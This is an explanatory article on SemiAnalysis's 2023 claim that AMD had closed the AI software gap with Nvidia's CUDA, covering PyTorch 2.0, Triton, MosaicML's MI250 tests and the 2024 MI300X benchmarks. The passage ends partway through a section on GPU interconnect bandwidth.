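# SemiAnalysis's "AMD AI Software Solved" (June 2023) and the debate over Nvidia's CUDA moat

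## Why AI software favoured Nvidia, and how PyTorch 2.0 and Triton were meant to change that

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from Nvidia. Nvidia's lead rests partly on its chips and partly on CUDA, the proprietary platform of compilers and libraries it introduced in 2006 for programming them. People in the industry call this software advantage the "CUDA moat". AI tools tend to work first and best on Nvidia's chips, so buyers hesitate to switch even when a rival such as AMD offers competitive hardware. In June 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in "AMD AI Software Solved" that new open-source tools had closed most of the software gap. Eighteen months later, the firm benchmarked AMD's MI300X chip and concluded that the CUDA moat remained.

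SemiAnalysis is a newsletter and research firm that covers AI and the semiconductor industry. Its founder, Dylan Patel, follows Nvidia so closely that, by his account to The Information in 2026, the company briefly barred him from its events. Nvidia's chief executive has since praised him from the stage.

The technical case behind the June article dates from that January, when Patel (2023) predicted in *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* that CUDA would stop being the default software for machine learning. Understanding the prediction requires some knowledge of the software that connects a researcher's code to the chip.

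### From PyTorch code to the chip

Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a Python framework that began at Meta. Each line of the model applies an operator, such as addition or matrix multiplication, to arrays of numbers called tensors. The GPU runs these operators using kernels, small programs that each carry out one operator or several fused together. Some kernels come from the chipmaker's libraries, programmers write others by hand, and a compiler can generate the rest. The most important library handles general matrix multiplication (GEMM), which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model. When a model spans several GPUs, a communication library moves data between them.

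| Layer | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Compiler | TorchInductor and Triton, ending in Nvidia's PTX code | TorchInductor and Triton, ending in AMD machine code |
| Language for hand-written kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| GEMM libraries | cuBLAS, CUTLASS | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel |
| Other neural-network kernels | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL |

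AMD's column lists parts of ROCm, its largely open-source counterpart to CUDA, as given in AMD's *ROCm libraries* (2025). According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK components*, libraries whose names start with "roc" are native to AMD's GPUs, while those starting with "hip" copy the interfaces of their CUDA equivalents so that programmers can move a CUDA program across with few edits. RCCL is a fork of Nvidia's NCCL.

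PyTorch also imitates CUDA on AMD GPUs, where the user still types "cuda" as the device name. This choice was deliberate and, according to PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021), means existing models need very few code changes, if any. Add-ons with their own CUDA kernels can be ported too, because PyTorch's build tools automatically translate the CUDA source into HIP, as *Enabling PyTorch CUDA extensions for ROCm* (2023) describes. A good deal of PyTorch code could therefore run on AMD's chips before version 2.0, though its speed and reliability depended on the underlying kernels.

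### How PyTorch came to favour Nvidia

Patel attributes PyTorch's victory over Google's TensorFlow mainly to "eager mode", in which the framework runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, as ordinary Python does. Researchers can therefore inspect intermediate results and find mistakes. TensorFlow originally required users to define the whole computation as a graph before running an optimised version of it. This was faster in principle, but researchers preferred eager mode because it was easier to debug.

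Eager mode was convenient but added memory traffic, because the GPU writes each operation's result to its main memory and the next operation reads it back in. This mattered more with every generation of chips, because arithmetic sped up much faster than memory did. According to the version 2.0 announcement on PyTorch's *Get Started* page, computing had become about 15 times faster since 2017 and memory access about twice as fast. Patel cites measurements of BERT, the leading language model of 2018, in which compute-bound work made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. Nearly all the remaining time went on normalisations, activation functions and similar steps, which do hardly any arithmetic and mostly wait for data. By his account, even leading researchers did very well to reach 60 percent utilisation (achieved arithmetic speed divided by the chip's advertised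 peak) when they trained a large language model.

The standard remedy is operator fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Suppose a model applies three pointwise operations in a row, such as a scaling, an activation function and a clamp, to a tensor of 16,384 by 8,192 numbers. "Pointwise" means that each output number depends only on the input number in the same position. In BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number, the tensor occupies 268 MB. Run separately, each operation reads and writes 268 MB, so the three together move about 1.6 GB. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies all three operations while the number is still on the chip, and writes the result once, which moves 0.54 GB. At 2,039 GB/s, the peak memory bandwidth of the 80 GB version of Nvidia's A100, the separate kernels need at least 0.79 milliseconds and the fused one at least 0.26. The arithmetic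 would take a few hundredths of a millisecond, so faster arithmetic units would barely help.

Writing fused kernels by hand took CUDA expertise that most machine-learning researchers lacked, so PyTorch's developers kept adding ready-made operators, many of which fused a common sequence of operations into one. Users adopted them to save typing, often without noticing that their code also ran faster. Patel counts more than 2,000 operators by 2023. PyTorch's announcement gives the same total but says it includes overloads (variants of an operator for different kinds of argument). Without those, the count is a little over 1,200.

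This created the lock-in, because engineers quickly tuned each new operator for Nvidia's GPUs and for no others. A chip start-up that wanted to run PyTorch properly had to write and optimise some 2,000 kernels while the list kept growing. Nvidia did much of the tuning itself. *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3* (2025), by Chris Lattner, who runs Modular, a company selling software that competes with CUDA, describes how Nvidia took low-level work off the framework teams by refining libraries such as cuDNN. Google and Meta were content to let it, he writes, because their best engineers had other priorities. Researchers then kept the techniques that ran well on the Nvidia GPUs they had, so model designs came to suit those chips' ratio of computing power to memory. Patel still held this view in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, in which he argued that DeepSeek, a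 Chinese AI lab, had shaped part of its model for one generation of Nvidia chips.

### The proposed way out

PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, added a compiler that users switch on with one line, torch.compile. The compiler was meant to give eager-mode programs the optimisations of graph mode. As a side effect, it breaks a model down into a short list of simple operations before generating any chip-specific code, which appealed to Nvidia's competitors.

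The first component, TorchDynamo, reads a function's bytecode (the low-level instructions that Python executes) just before Python runs the function, and records the PyTorch operations as a graph. It also generates "guards", which quickly check on later calls whether the graph is still valid. When it reaches code it cannot record, such as a call to an outside library, it ends the graph, lets Python run that code normally, and starts a new graph afterwards.

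Earlier capture tools had failed on about half of real programs. PyTorch's developers tried TorchDynamo on more than 7,000 GitHub projects and reported success on 99 percent. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the compiler's own developers, reports a harder test on 80 varied open-source models. TorchDynamo worked on 74 of them, compared with 36 for TorchScript, an older tool. It captured 52 of those 74 models as a single unbroken graph.

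For training, a component called AOTAutograd then derives the backward pass, the calculation that determines how to adjust the model's weights. At this stage the compiler also rewrites complicated operators in terms of simpler ones. For example, a base-2 logarithm becomes a natural logarithm multiplied by a constant. The project behind this step, PrimTorch, aimed to reduce the 2,000 operators to about 250, but the compiler that Ansel and colleagues describe still accepted 433 directly. It used PyTorch's existing kernel for any operator it did not recognise.

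TorchInductor then translates the graph into loops built from about 50 basic operations (54 in the 2024 paper), most of which do elementary mathematics or load and store data. To fuse kernels, it lists every legal fusion, ranks them largely by how much memory traffic each would save, applies the best ones, and repeats until none remain. It would fuse the three pointwise operations in the example above into one kernel with no effort from the user.

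Finally, TorchInductor writes the fused kernels in Triton, OpenAI's open-source language for GPU kernels, which looks like Python. A CUDA programmer directs individual threads and decides which data to keep in the chip's small fast memory, whereas Triton code specifies only what to do with a block of numbers. Triton's compiler arranges the memory accesses and the scheduling. In Ansel and colleagues' sample kernel for the base-2 logarithm, each copy of the program finds its block, masks off positions past the end of the tensor, loads the block, takes the logarithm, multiplies by the constant and stores the result. The compiler converts the kernel to LLVM's intermediate representation, a format that many compilers share, and from that generates PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction code. Another chipmaker could in principle replace that last conversion and keep the earlier steps. PyTorch still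 used the same process in mid-2026, as *Optimus* (2026) describes.

Patel concluded that OpenAI and Meta had taken control of the software stack and that "Nvidia's moat will be permanently weakened". He also asked why Nvidia had not built a simplified CUDA for researchers itself, as it later did.

### What a rival would still have to supply

The shorter list of operations reduced the work for chipmakers, and PyTorch offered them two places to connect. A company with its own compiler could take the graph after AOTAutograd and handle the rest itself. A company without one could connect lower down, at TorchInductor, and provide only the translation from its loops to machine code. But the announcement lists only pointwise operations, reductions such as sums, scatter and gather, and window operations as covered by those loops, and does not mention matrix multiplication there.

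Patel concedes in passing that Triton does not particularly help with matrix multiplications, which GPUs already performed very efficiently. He sees its value in pointwise operations and in larger fused kernels that include a multiplication. This limitation matters little on an Nvidia GPU, because cuBLAS is already fast, but it matters a lot for a competitor whose matrix multiplication library is slower. If the model multiplies the tensor from the fusion example by an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the GPU has to perform about 2.2 trillion operations, which takes an A100 at least 7 milliseconds at its advertised peak. A library that ran 10 percent slower than that would add 0.7 milliseconds, more than the 0.53 milliseconds that fusion saved.

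Measurements of the finished compiler support this. Ansel and colleagues switched off its optimisations one at a time while running Hugging Face models, mostly language models, on an A100. With every optimisation on, training ran 1.45 times as fast as in eager mode. Without fusion and the closely related step of inlining, it ran at 0.59 times eager speed, because the compiler had split well-tuned operators into smaller ones and could no longer recombine them. When Nvidia's libraries handled matrix multiplication instead of Triton's kernels, training still ran at 1.41 times eager speed. Triton's kernels might add more on a chip with a poor matrix-multiplication library, but somebody would have to make Triton generate fast matrix multiplications for that chip, which is much the same work as tuning the library.

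PyTorch's torch.compile left communication between GPUs to separate libraries, so it could not make a slow library faster. In the simplest form of multi-GPU training, each GPU holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data, and then combines its results with those of the other GPUs. PyTorch's developers found that compiling the whole model as one graph prevented the GPUs from communicating while they computed. They therefore cut the graph into pieces and let the communication happen between them, through NCCL on Nvidia's chips and RCCL on AMD's.

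A rival also still needed the old kernels for PyTorch's full set of operators, because compiling is optional in PyTorch 2.0 and programs that don't use it run in eager mode as before. AMD was better placed than a start-up, since it could translate PyTorch's CUDA code into HIP, but translated code still needs tuning for a different chip. Patel notes that the best choice of which operations to fuse varies significantly between architectures.

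That kind of work can quickly become specific to one chip, as happened with attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Patel cites FlashAttention, a fused kernel that computes attention with far less memory traffic, as an example of what Triton is good for. Lattner points out that FlashAttention's third version ran only on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

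In January 2023, support for other AI chips was still only planned. PyTorch's developers listed both Nvidia and AMD as targets for Triton in their announcement, but cautioned that TorchInductor supported only CPUs and two generations of Nvidia GPUs. Patel also wrote that Triton officially supported only Nvidia, with other vendors to follow. Patel, PyTorch's developers, and Ansel and colleagues published GPU speedups only for Nvidia hardware. Patel's figure for training on the A100, an 86 percent improvement, was higher than the average of 43 percent across 163 models in PyTorch's announcement and the 41 percent that Ansel and colleagues later measured. He expected larger gains on chips with less mature software, which was a reasonable guess, but nobody had yet tested it with this compiler on an AMD GPU. His article includes a defence of Nvidia's position in AI training, but that section is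 behind the newsletter's paywall.

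## What the June 2023 article claimed, and the tests behind it

On 12 June 2023, SemiAnalysis's *AMD MI300* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) called AMD's hardware "barely a footnote in the AI spending bonanza". AMD's 2021 chip, the MI250X, powered the Frontier supercomputer but had not won over any of the big cloud companies, so a lot depended on the MI300 series due later that year. SemiAnalysis published *AMD AI Software Solved* later in June.

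The article's main claim was that AMD hardware was "now just as easy to use as Nvidia hardware". SemiAnalysis credited PyTorch 2.0 and the training tools of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train their own language models. The subtitle was "Matching Nvidia Performance With 0 Code Changes With MosaicML", but in the text SemiAnalysis said only that AMD was close to matching Nvidia. AMD hardware still lacked Triton support, which SemiAnalysis expected to be complete by the end of the year. It also said the speed gap would shrink as AMD's software improved and MosaicML adopted a Triton version of FlashAttention.

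SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that the largest training jobs were a harder case. Researchers training fairly small language models on Nvidia's chips could already leave low-level code to the compiler, but bigger models and clusters relied more on custom CUDA kernels and hand-scheduled communication. The article's discussion of MI300X pricing and Nvidia's remaining strengths is behind a paywall.

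The performance figures came from MosaicML, which Databricks had just agreed to buy for $1.3 billion. MosaicML's chief technology officer, Hanlin Tang, said in Reuters' *AMD's AI chips could match Nvidia's offerings, software firm says* (2023) that AMD had not paid for the research. But MosaicML had reason to hope for a good result, because its customers were struggling to get Nvidia GPUs and it wanted to show them an alternative.

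### One server of MI250s

MosaicML had received its first MI250s only that quarter, after years of working with Nvidia's A100. *Training LLMs with AMD MI250 GPUs and MosaicML*, by Abhi Venigalla, compares one server of four MI250s with servers of eight A100s, in both the 40 GB and 80 GB versions. Venigalla trained MosaicML's MPT language models, with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, on each server in BF16. He used the same scripts throughout but tuned the number of sequences each GPU processed at a time for each system. PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallelism (FSDP) divided each model's weights among the GPUs, which then had to exchange them during training.

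On average, each MI250 processed 80 percent as many tokens per second as a 40 GB A100 and 73 percent as many as an 80 GB A100. Tang thought further AMD software updates would close the gap, and told Reuters that at the right price the chips were already "essentially interchangeable".

Venigalla also tested whether the AMD chips trained a model correctly. Starting from the same checkpoint, he trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about a billion tokens, once on MI250s and once on A100s. The two loss curves, which track the model's prediction error, were nearly identical. In a third run, he moved the model between the two systems every 200 batches, and it trained normally. This was good evidence that AMD's kernels and communication library worked correctly, at least for a small model on one server.

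Comparing speed per GPU slightly flatters AMD's software, because the MI250 is the faster chip on paper. Its advertised BF16 peak is 362 TFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second), while both A100s peak at 312. Since the chips trained the same models, one can estimate their relative utilisation by adjusting the throughput ratio for the difference in peaks:

0.73 × 312 / 362 ≈ 0.63

The MI250 achieved about 63 percent of the 80 GB A100's utilisation and 69 percent of the 40 GB version's. Memory is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because the MI250 had more of it than either A100 and about 60 percent more bandwidth than the 80 GB model.

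But some of the shortfall may come from the chip itself. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which describes a later training project on Frontier, includes a search for the fastest matrix multiplication on the closely related MI250X. Software treats each half of that chip as a separate GPU with a nominal peak of 192 TFLOP/s. The best result over a wide range of matrix sizes was 125 TFLOP/s, or 65 percent of the peak. That measurement can't show whether the cause is a poor library or a chip that can't sustain its advertised speed. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, who cares about training speed per dollar, but it matters for estimating the potential gain from better software.

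### What actually ran on the AMD chips

The claim of "no code changes" was true in a narrow sense. MosaicML's training code, LLM Foundry, was ordinary PyTorch, and PyTorch redirected its CUDA calls to AMD's libraries. But Venigalla's instructions required users to install AMD's version of FlashAttention separately and to change two settings, to replace the default Triton attention kernel with the AMD one and a fused version of the loss function with PyTorch's standard one.

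Only the Nvidia GPUs ran attention in Triton, even though Triton was in the article's title. Venigalla does not report using torch.compile either. In a follow-up that October, he summed up the June result as showing that PyTorch ran smoothly on AMD GPUs in eager mode. The test was therefore good evidence for PyTorch's compatibility layer, which predated version 2.0, but it provided very little evidence about Patel's January argument that a compiler and Triton would free PyTorch from Nvidia's hand-tuned kernels.

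The compiler already ran on AMD hardware by then. In a post published by PyTorch (2023) that April, AMD described torch.compile as a beta feature on its GPUs, using a new AMD backend for Triton. AMD's engineers trained 45 Hugging Face models on half an MI250 and reported an average speedup of up to 1.54 times over eager mode on 44 of them. Both modes ran on the same chip, so the result doesn't measure how AMD's performance compared with Nvidia's.

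Attention was a likely cause of the missing speed. A transformer normally splits this step among many "heads", each working on its own slice of the data. Venigalla also tried a proxy model with a single head, which needs the same amount of matrix multiplication in attention but much less of the work in between. The MI250's speed rose to 94 percent of the 40 GB A100's and 85 percent of the 80 GB version's. He took this as a sign that a better attention kernel would help. That alone would probably not have recovered all the missing speed, because even in this favourable case the MI250 was slower than the 80 GB A100, which has a lower peak speed.

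Software for Nvidia's GPUs was improving too. In July, a month after the test, *FlashAttention-2* (2023) introduced an attention kernel that ran 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast on an A100 as the earlier Triton version. With it, the A100 reached up to 225 TFLOP/s, or 72 percent of its peak, when training small GPT-style models.

### Larger runs on the same generation of chips

The June test used a single server, so it could not measure how well AMD GPUs worked together across a network. By October, Venigalla had access to 32 servers with 128 MI250s in AMD's cloud. In *Training LLMs at Scale with AMD MI250 GPUs*, he reports training a 7-billion-parameter model at 166 TFLOP/s per GPU on one server and 159 on all 32, a loss of 4 percent. He kept the total batch size fixed, which makes scaling harder because each GPU gets less work as the cluster grows. FSDP helped by spreading the weights across more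 GPUs, which left more memory free on each one.

He also trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch on 64 MI250s, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Training was stable, and both models scored slightly higher on average than Cerebras-GPT models with the same parameter counts and token budgets. These results make a serious numerical fault unlikely, but they are a less direct check than the June comparison, in which the same model was trained on both companies' chips.

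A newer version of ROCm and an AMD port of FlashAttention-2 had made the MI250 13% faster than in June. The table shows the MI250's speed relative to each A100 in Venigalla's two tests, and its relative utilisation, calculated as above.

| Test | Speed vs A100 40 GB | Speed vs A100 80 GB | Utilisation vs A100 40 GB | Utilisation vs A100 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 80% | 73% | 69% | 63% |
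| June, one-head proxy | 94% | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| October | 85% | 77% | 73% | 66% |

After a 13 percent improvement in four months, the MI250 reached 85 percent of the 40 GB A100's speed and 77 percent of the 80 GB version's. It would have reached about 90 and 82 percent if the A100s' speed had not changed, which implies that they had become 6 or 7 percent faster over the same period. The gap was still narrowing, as SemiAnalysis had predicted.

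AMD's training runs still used a kernel written for ROCm. Venigalla said AMD had added its GPUs to Triton as a third-party backend, and he expected to use one Triton attention kernel on both AMD and Nvidia chips soon. He also listed a growing group of users, including Moreh, which had trained a 221-billion-parameter model on 1,200 MI250s.

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) provided evidence from outside MosaicML and AMD. Researchers using Frontier reached 38 percent of the MI250X's peak with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36 percent with 175 billion and 32 percent with a trillion. SemiAnalysis had quoted 51.4 percent for Nvidia's own software with a 175-billion-parameter model on Nvidia hardware. The machines and settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but AMD's utilisation was again around 70 percent of Nvidia's.

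The trillion-parameter run lasted ten steps. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, complained that headlines had presented this speed test as a finished model. He still thought the work was important because the team had ported a good Nvidia training framework to AMD GPUs, which suggested that AMD could also benefit from years of investment in Nvidia's software.

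Getting good results on Frontier could take more than PyTorch's standard installation. *Sequence Length Scaling in Vision Transformers for Scientific Images on Frontier* (2024) describes PyTorch's built-in FlashAttention-2 as still experimental on AMD GPUs. FlashAttention-2 saved at least half the memory but brought only a small gain in speed, which the paper attributes to the software rather than the chip. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* also reports trouble with PyTorch's built-in attention and used AMD's separate version, as MosaicML had. Its standard training setup hung repeatedly beyond 128 to 256 servers, well above Venigalla's 32, even with the plugin that AMD's communication library needed for Frontier's network.

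### The MI300X launch

AMD released the MI300X on 6 December 2023, promising "leadership performance" in both training and running large language models (AMD, 2023). Databricks, which by then owned MosaicML, appeared at the launch and described ROCm as very easy to add to its software, according to Smith and Bonshor's *The AMD Advancing AI & Instinct MI300 Launch Live Blog* (2023). AMD's president, Victor Peng, said 62,000 models were running on the company's AI chips, which is evidence of compatibility more than speed. HPCwire's *AMD's Horsepower-packed MI300X GPU Beats Nvidia's Upcoming H200* (2023) still described AMD's AI software as lagging behind CUDA and cited the developer George Hotz's complaints about its documentation and support.

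SemiAnalysis had expected Triton to fully support AMD's GPUs by the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said in a statement for the launch that the standard version would support them starting with "the upcoming 3.0 release".

The launch also gave SemiAnalysis its first public training figures for the MI300X, the chip it had been looking forward to in June. The footnotes to AMD's *Advancing AI Keynote* describe one training test, in which AMD fine-tuned MosaicML's 30-billion-parameter MPT model on eight MI300X chips and on eight Nvidia H100s. The test again used LLM Foundry, with pre-release versions of both LLM Foundry and ROCm on the AMD side.

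Patel and Nishball (2023), in *AMD MI300 Performance*, calculated that the MI300X had achieved less than 30 percent of its theoretical peak in training, whereas Nvidia's chips frequently achieved 40 percent. AMD could still match the H100 because the MI300X's peak was much higher, at 1,307 TFLOP/s compared with 989. Thirty percent of 1,307 is 392, and 40 percent of 989 is 396. AMD was, in effect, using a bigger chip to make up for less efficient software. The MI300X's utilisation was at most 75 percent of Nvidia's, a little better than the MI250's had been in October, though the models and chips were different.

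They traced the problem to two kernels. AMD's matrix multiplications reached only about half the chip's theoretical speed, and FlashAttention-2 still worked poorly in the backward pass, partly because FlashAttention relies on keeping blocks of data in a small, fast memory that the programmer controls, and AMD's was smaller than Nvidia's.

Almost all of AMD's other benchmarks covered only the forward pass, in which a model produces its output. Inference (running a finished model) needs only this pass, but training also needs the backward pass, which involves roughly twice as much arithmetic. AMD's FlashAttention-2 comparison, for example, timed only the forward kernel. Even in that test, Patel and Nishball put AMD's lead at 10 to 20 percent, well below its advantage in hardware specifications. They were more impressed by AMD's 40 percent lead in response time for Llama 2 70B, Meta's language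 model, in a test that made better use of the MI300X's extra memory bandwidth.

Nvidia disputed the inference results and published its own, using its TensorRT-LLM software instead of the open-source vLLM that AMD had run on both chips. AMD replied on 15 December with new measurements on Llama 2 70B. With vLLM on both chips, AMD's chip was now 2.1 times as fast as the H100, up from 1.4 times in November, which shows how quickly AMD's software was improving. The lead fell to 1.3 times when the H100 ran TensorRT-LLM at the same precision. By AMD's own figures, then, switching from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM made the H100 about 1.6 times as fast on this task.

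Patel and Nishball did not withdraw the June verdict. They wrote that most existing models ran on AMD's chips without modification, in eager mode and with torch.compile, but that AMD lacked performance optimisation. They expected the MI300X to keep gaining on the H100 over the next "handful of months". All of this was based on AMD's launch figures. SemiAnalysis published its own training benchmarks for the first time a year later, in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*.

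## The December 2024 benchmark of the MI300X against the H100 and H200

SemiAnalysis spent five months on the benchmark and published it on 22 December 2024 with "CUDA Moat Still Alive" in the title. It compared the MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more and faster memory. Six cloud companies lent the machines, including TensorWave, whose investors include AMD's venture arm.

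Nvidia and AMD both helped with the benchmark. SemiAnalysis shared its code and early results with them, sent each a draft on 15 November and asked for final fixes by the 25th. Nvidia assigned one engineer, who had little to do because SemiAnalysis ran into no Nvidia bugs. Dozens of AMD engineers worked through SemiAnalysis's bug reports. When SemiAnalysis told both companies that it would publish on 20 December, AMD asked it to wait for a newer build, and SemiAnalysis agreed.

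The training tests used ordinary PyTorch code with its built-in attention function and torch.compile, so they tested Patel's compiler argument more directly than MosaicML's runs, which had relied on eager mode. SemiAnalysis trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-style model, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a four-layer slice of Llama 3 70B. It argued that four layers were enough because a transformer repeats the same layer many times and because large training runs put only a few layers on each server.

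### Which AMD software to test

Nvidia's chips ran the stable public release throughout. For AMD, SemiAnalysis reported four builds, and the winner depends on which one the reader counts.

| AMD build | What it was | BF16 training against the H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable release | PyTorch 2.5.1, as an ordinary user installs it | Slower on all four models |
| Nightly, 19 December | Newest public code, not fully tested | Slower on all four |
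| Custom, 25 November | Image that AMD's principal engineers wrote for SemiAnalysis | Slower on all four |
| Development, 21 December | Experimental code not yet in AMD's main internal branch | Faster on both Llama tests, slower on GPT 1.5B, slightly slower than the H100 on Mistral |

SemiAnalysis told readers to judge by the stable releases, since hardly anyone compiles PyTorch and its dependencies from source. AMD's custom image took about 60 commands and five hours to build, while Nvidia's installs with a single line. The development build also used a separate library to compute attention instead of PyTorch's own function, which AMD's documentation recommended. SemiAnalysis expected the build's improvements to reach ordinary users in one or two quarters, by which time Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, would be on sale.

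AMD had a reasonable case too. The development build showed that the MI300X could beat the H100 on a standard model, so at least part of its deficit came from software that AMD could fix. SemiAnalysis also noted that AMD often gives customers custom software images, so a large buyer with AMD's engineers on call might never use the stable release. But comparing the development build with the H100 favours AMD, because Nvidia's engineers had not hand-tuned anything for the test. The stable release is the right test of the June 2023 claim about ease of use.

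### Matrix multiplication

Before training any models, SemiAnalysis timed matrix multiplication by itself, mostly using matrix sizes from Meta's Llama 70B. It cleared the chip's cache between runs and took the median speed. Another benchmark circulating online at the time had shown the MI300X performing close to the H100, but SemiAnalysis said that benchmark didn't clear the cache properly and reported only the fastest run.

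The table shows the results in TFLOP/s. FP8 is an 8-bit number format that roughly doubles a chip's peak speed compared with BF16. AMD's FP8 peak comes from a conference presentation by AMD (2024).

| Format | Chip | Advertised peak | Measured | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | H100 | 989 | about 720 | 73% |
| BF16 | MI300X | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| FP8 | H100 | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% |
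| FP8 | MI300X | 2,615 | about 990 | 38% |

On paper, the MI300X was 32 percent faster than the H100 and H200 in BF16, but in the benchmark it was 14 percent slower. In FP8 it was about 23 percent slower. The MI300X's BF16 result came from a custom software image with many environment settings, and the standard release was even slower.

The MI300X's BF16 utilisation was about 65 percent of the H100's. Venigalla's October 2023 test had put the MI250's utilisation at 66 percent of the 80 GB A100's, although he measured whole training runs. The MI300X's utilisation also showed little sign of progress since its launch, when Patel and Nishball had put it at about half in matrix multiplication.

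SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software for the shortfall, but some of it may come from the chip, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes. AMD's Sander explains in *Posts by Ben Sander* that the highest speed a GPU can sustain is lower than its advertised peak and depends on how the chip manages its clock frequency as well as on software. Nvidia's chips also fell well short of their peaks.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, still uses the 620 figure to explain why CUDA remains dominant. The survey attributes the low speed partly to AMD's communication software, which can't be right, since multiplying matrices on one GPU requires no communication.

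### Training results

SemiAnalysis calculated training speed by multiplying the number of tokens a GPU processed per second by the arithmetic each token requires:

FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × heads × head dimension × sequence length × density

The parameter count leaves out the input embedding, which is a table lookup. "Density" is the share of all possible word pairs that the model's attention uses. It is about one half in standard causal attention, where each word draws on every earlier word. Mistral restricts each word to a window of recent ones, so its density is lower. SemiAnalysis calls this "non-causal" attention, which is a loose use of the term because a word still can't draw on later ones. Computing pairs outside the window doesn't count toward a chip's score, so software that can't skip them scores badly.

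AMD did worst on Mistral, where Nvidia's chips were more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X with the stable, nightly or custom build. The development build brought the MI300X close to the H100.

FP8 training worked only on AMD's custom and development builds. Three months before publication, it had either crashed or run slower than BF16. With the November image, the MI300X was fairly competitive with the H100 on Llama 3 8B and GPT 1.5B, but it was well behind on the Llama 70B slice and ran Mistral at about half the H100's speed. With the development build, it beat the H100 on Llama 3 8B but lost to the H200.

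On two servers, the H100 was 10 to 25 percent faster than the MI300X. MosaicML had tested only one server in June 2023, and wrote on the Databricks site that it was "fairly confident" standard Ethernet networking would work well for AMD too. Venigalla's later runs on up to 32 servers of MI250s scaled well. But a faster chip like the MI300X finishes its arithmetic sooner, which leaves less time to hide the communication between servers.

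### Where the faults were

Some of the bugs were unrelated to the speed of AMD's kernels. One was in the connection between PyTorch and AMD's libraries. PyTorch users can request a matrix multiplication through torch.matmul or F.linear, and on AMD chips both pass the work to one of two AMD libraries. For months torch.matmul called hipBLASLt, which AMD had optimised for the MI300X, while F.linear called the slower rocBLAS. Most users rely on F.linear, so they got slow multiplications even though AMD had already written faster code. AMD fixed the bug after SemiAnalysis reported it.

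Each library contains many algorithms and has to select one for a given matrix size. Nvidia's usually selected a good one, but AMD's usually did not. AMD suggested a PyTorch feature that tries the alternatives on the user's machine, but this took an hour or two, and users had to repeat it after even minor code changes. The feature also leaked more than 25 GB of memory when SemiAnalysis tried it.

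For a couple of months in the summer of 2024, a faulty kernel made the backward pass of PyTorch's built-in FlashAttention run below 20 TFLOP/s on the MI300X, about 1.5 percent of the chip's peak. If this step made up 5 percent of a model's arithmetic and everything else ran at 400 TFLOP/s, the slow 5 percent would take slightly longer than the other 95 percent. SemiAnalysis says that nobody at AMD noticed until the company received a bug report with a detailed timing profile.

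Zyphra, an AI company that trains its own models, says AMD's separate port of FlashAttention-2 also still had the weak backward pass that Patel and Nishball had noted at the MI300X's launch. It says this was partly why many organisations had settled on training with H100s and using MI300Xs for inference.

The trouble with FlexAttention was a compiler problem, which makes it the most relevant of these faults to Patel's 2023 argument. Meta's PyTorch team released FlexAttention in August 2024 so that researchers could describe a new kind of attention in a few lines of Python and have torch.compile generate a fused kernel. Previously, a variant such as Mistral's could take weeks of work in CUDA or HIP. FlexAttention skips unneeded parts of the calculation, which according to SemiAnalysis can make sliding-window attention 10 to 20 times faster. It worked on Nvidia's GPUs from the start, but until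 days before SemiAnalysis published, it had bugs on the MI300X, some of which stopped models from training correctly. SemiAnalysis put the delay at about six months, which seems to include the wait for the next stable PyTorch release.

### Testing at AMD

SemiAnalysis attributed these bugs to AMD's testing and release process. Its best evidence is a crash when users combined AMD's attention layer with torch.compile. AMD fixed it internally on 30 May 2024, but the fix didn't reach any public build, including the nightlies, until October, after somebody pointed out the bug. AMD's engineers often worked on custom images, so they could easily miss faults that every outside user would encounter.

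AMD's head of AI had said that the company ran more than 200,000 tests every night. SemiAnalysis doubted that these included proper checks for lost speed or numerical errors. PyTorch's continuous integration (CI), the automated tests that run on each code change, used hundreds of Nvidia GPUs but, according to *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), no MI300Xs before the December article. Meta, PyTorch's lead maintainer, didn't use the MI300X for its production training, so its engineers were less likely to find AMD's bugs in their work.

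The diagnosis is an inference from outside the company, but the five-month delay to a finished fix is hard to explain any other way. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, met Patel for 90 minutes soon after publication and, by Patel's account in The Decoder (2024), acknowledged the gaps.

### Communication between GPUs

The connections between GPUs in an MI300X server were a hardware limit that better testing would not have fixed. AMD and Nvidia advertise almost the same speed for each GPU's links to the others, 448 and 450 GB/s, but they wire the GPUs differently. Nvidia connects its GPUs through switches, so any two can exchange data at the full 450 GB/s. AMD links every pair directly. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of the MI300X's power use, describes seven 64 GB/s links on each chip, one to each of the other GPUs in the server. A chip reaches 448 GB/s only when it uses all seven at once.

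Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, give a formula for a group of n GPUs:

bandwidth per GPU = (n − 1) × 64 GB/s

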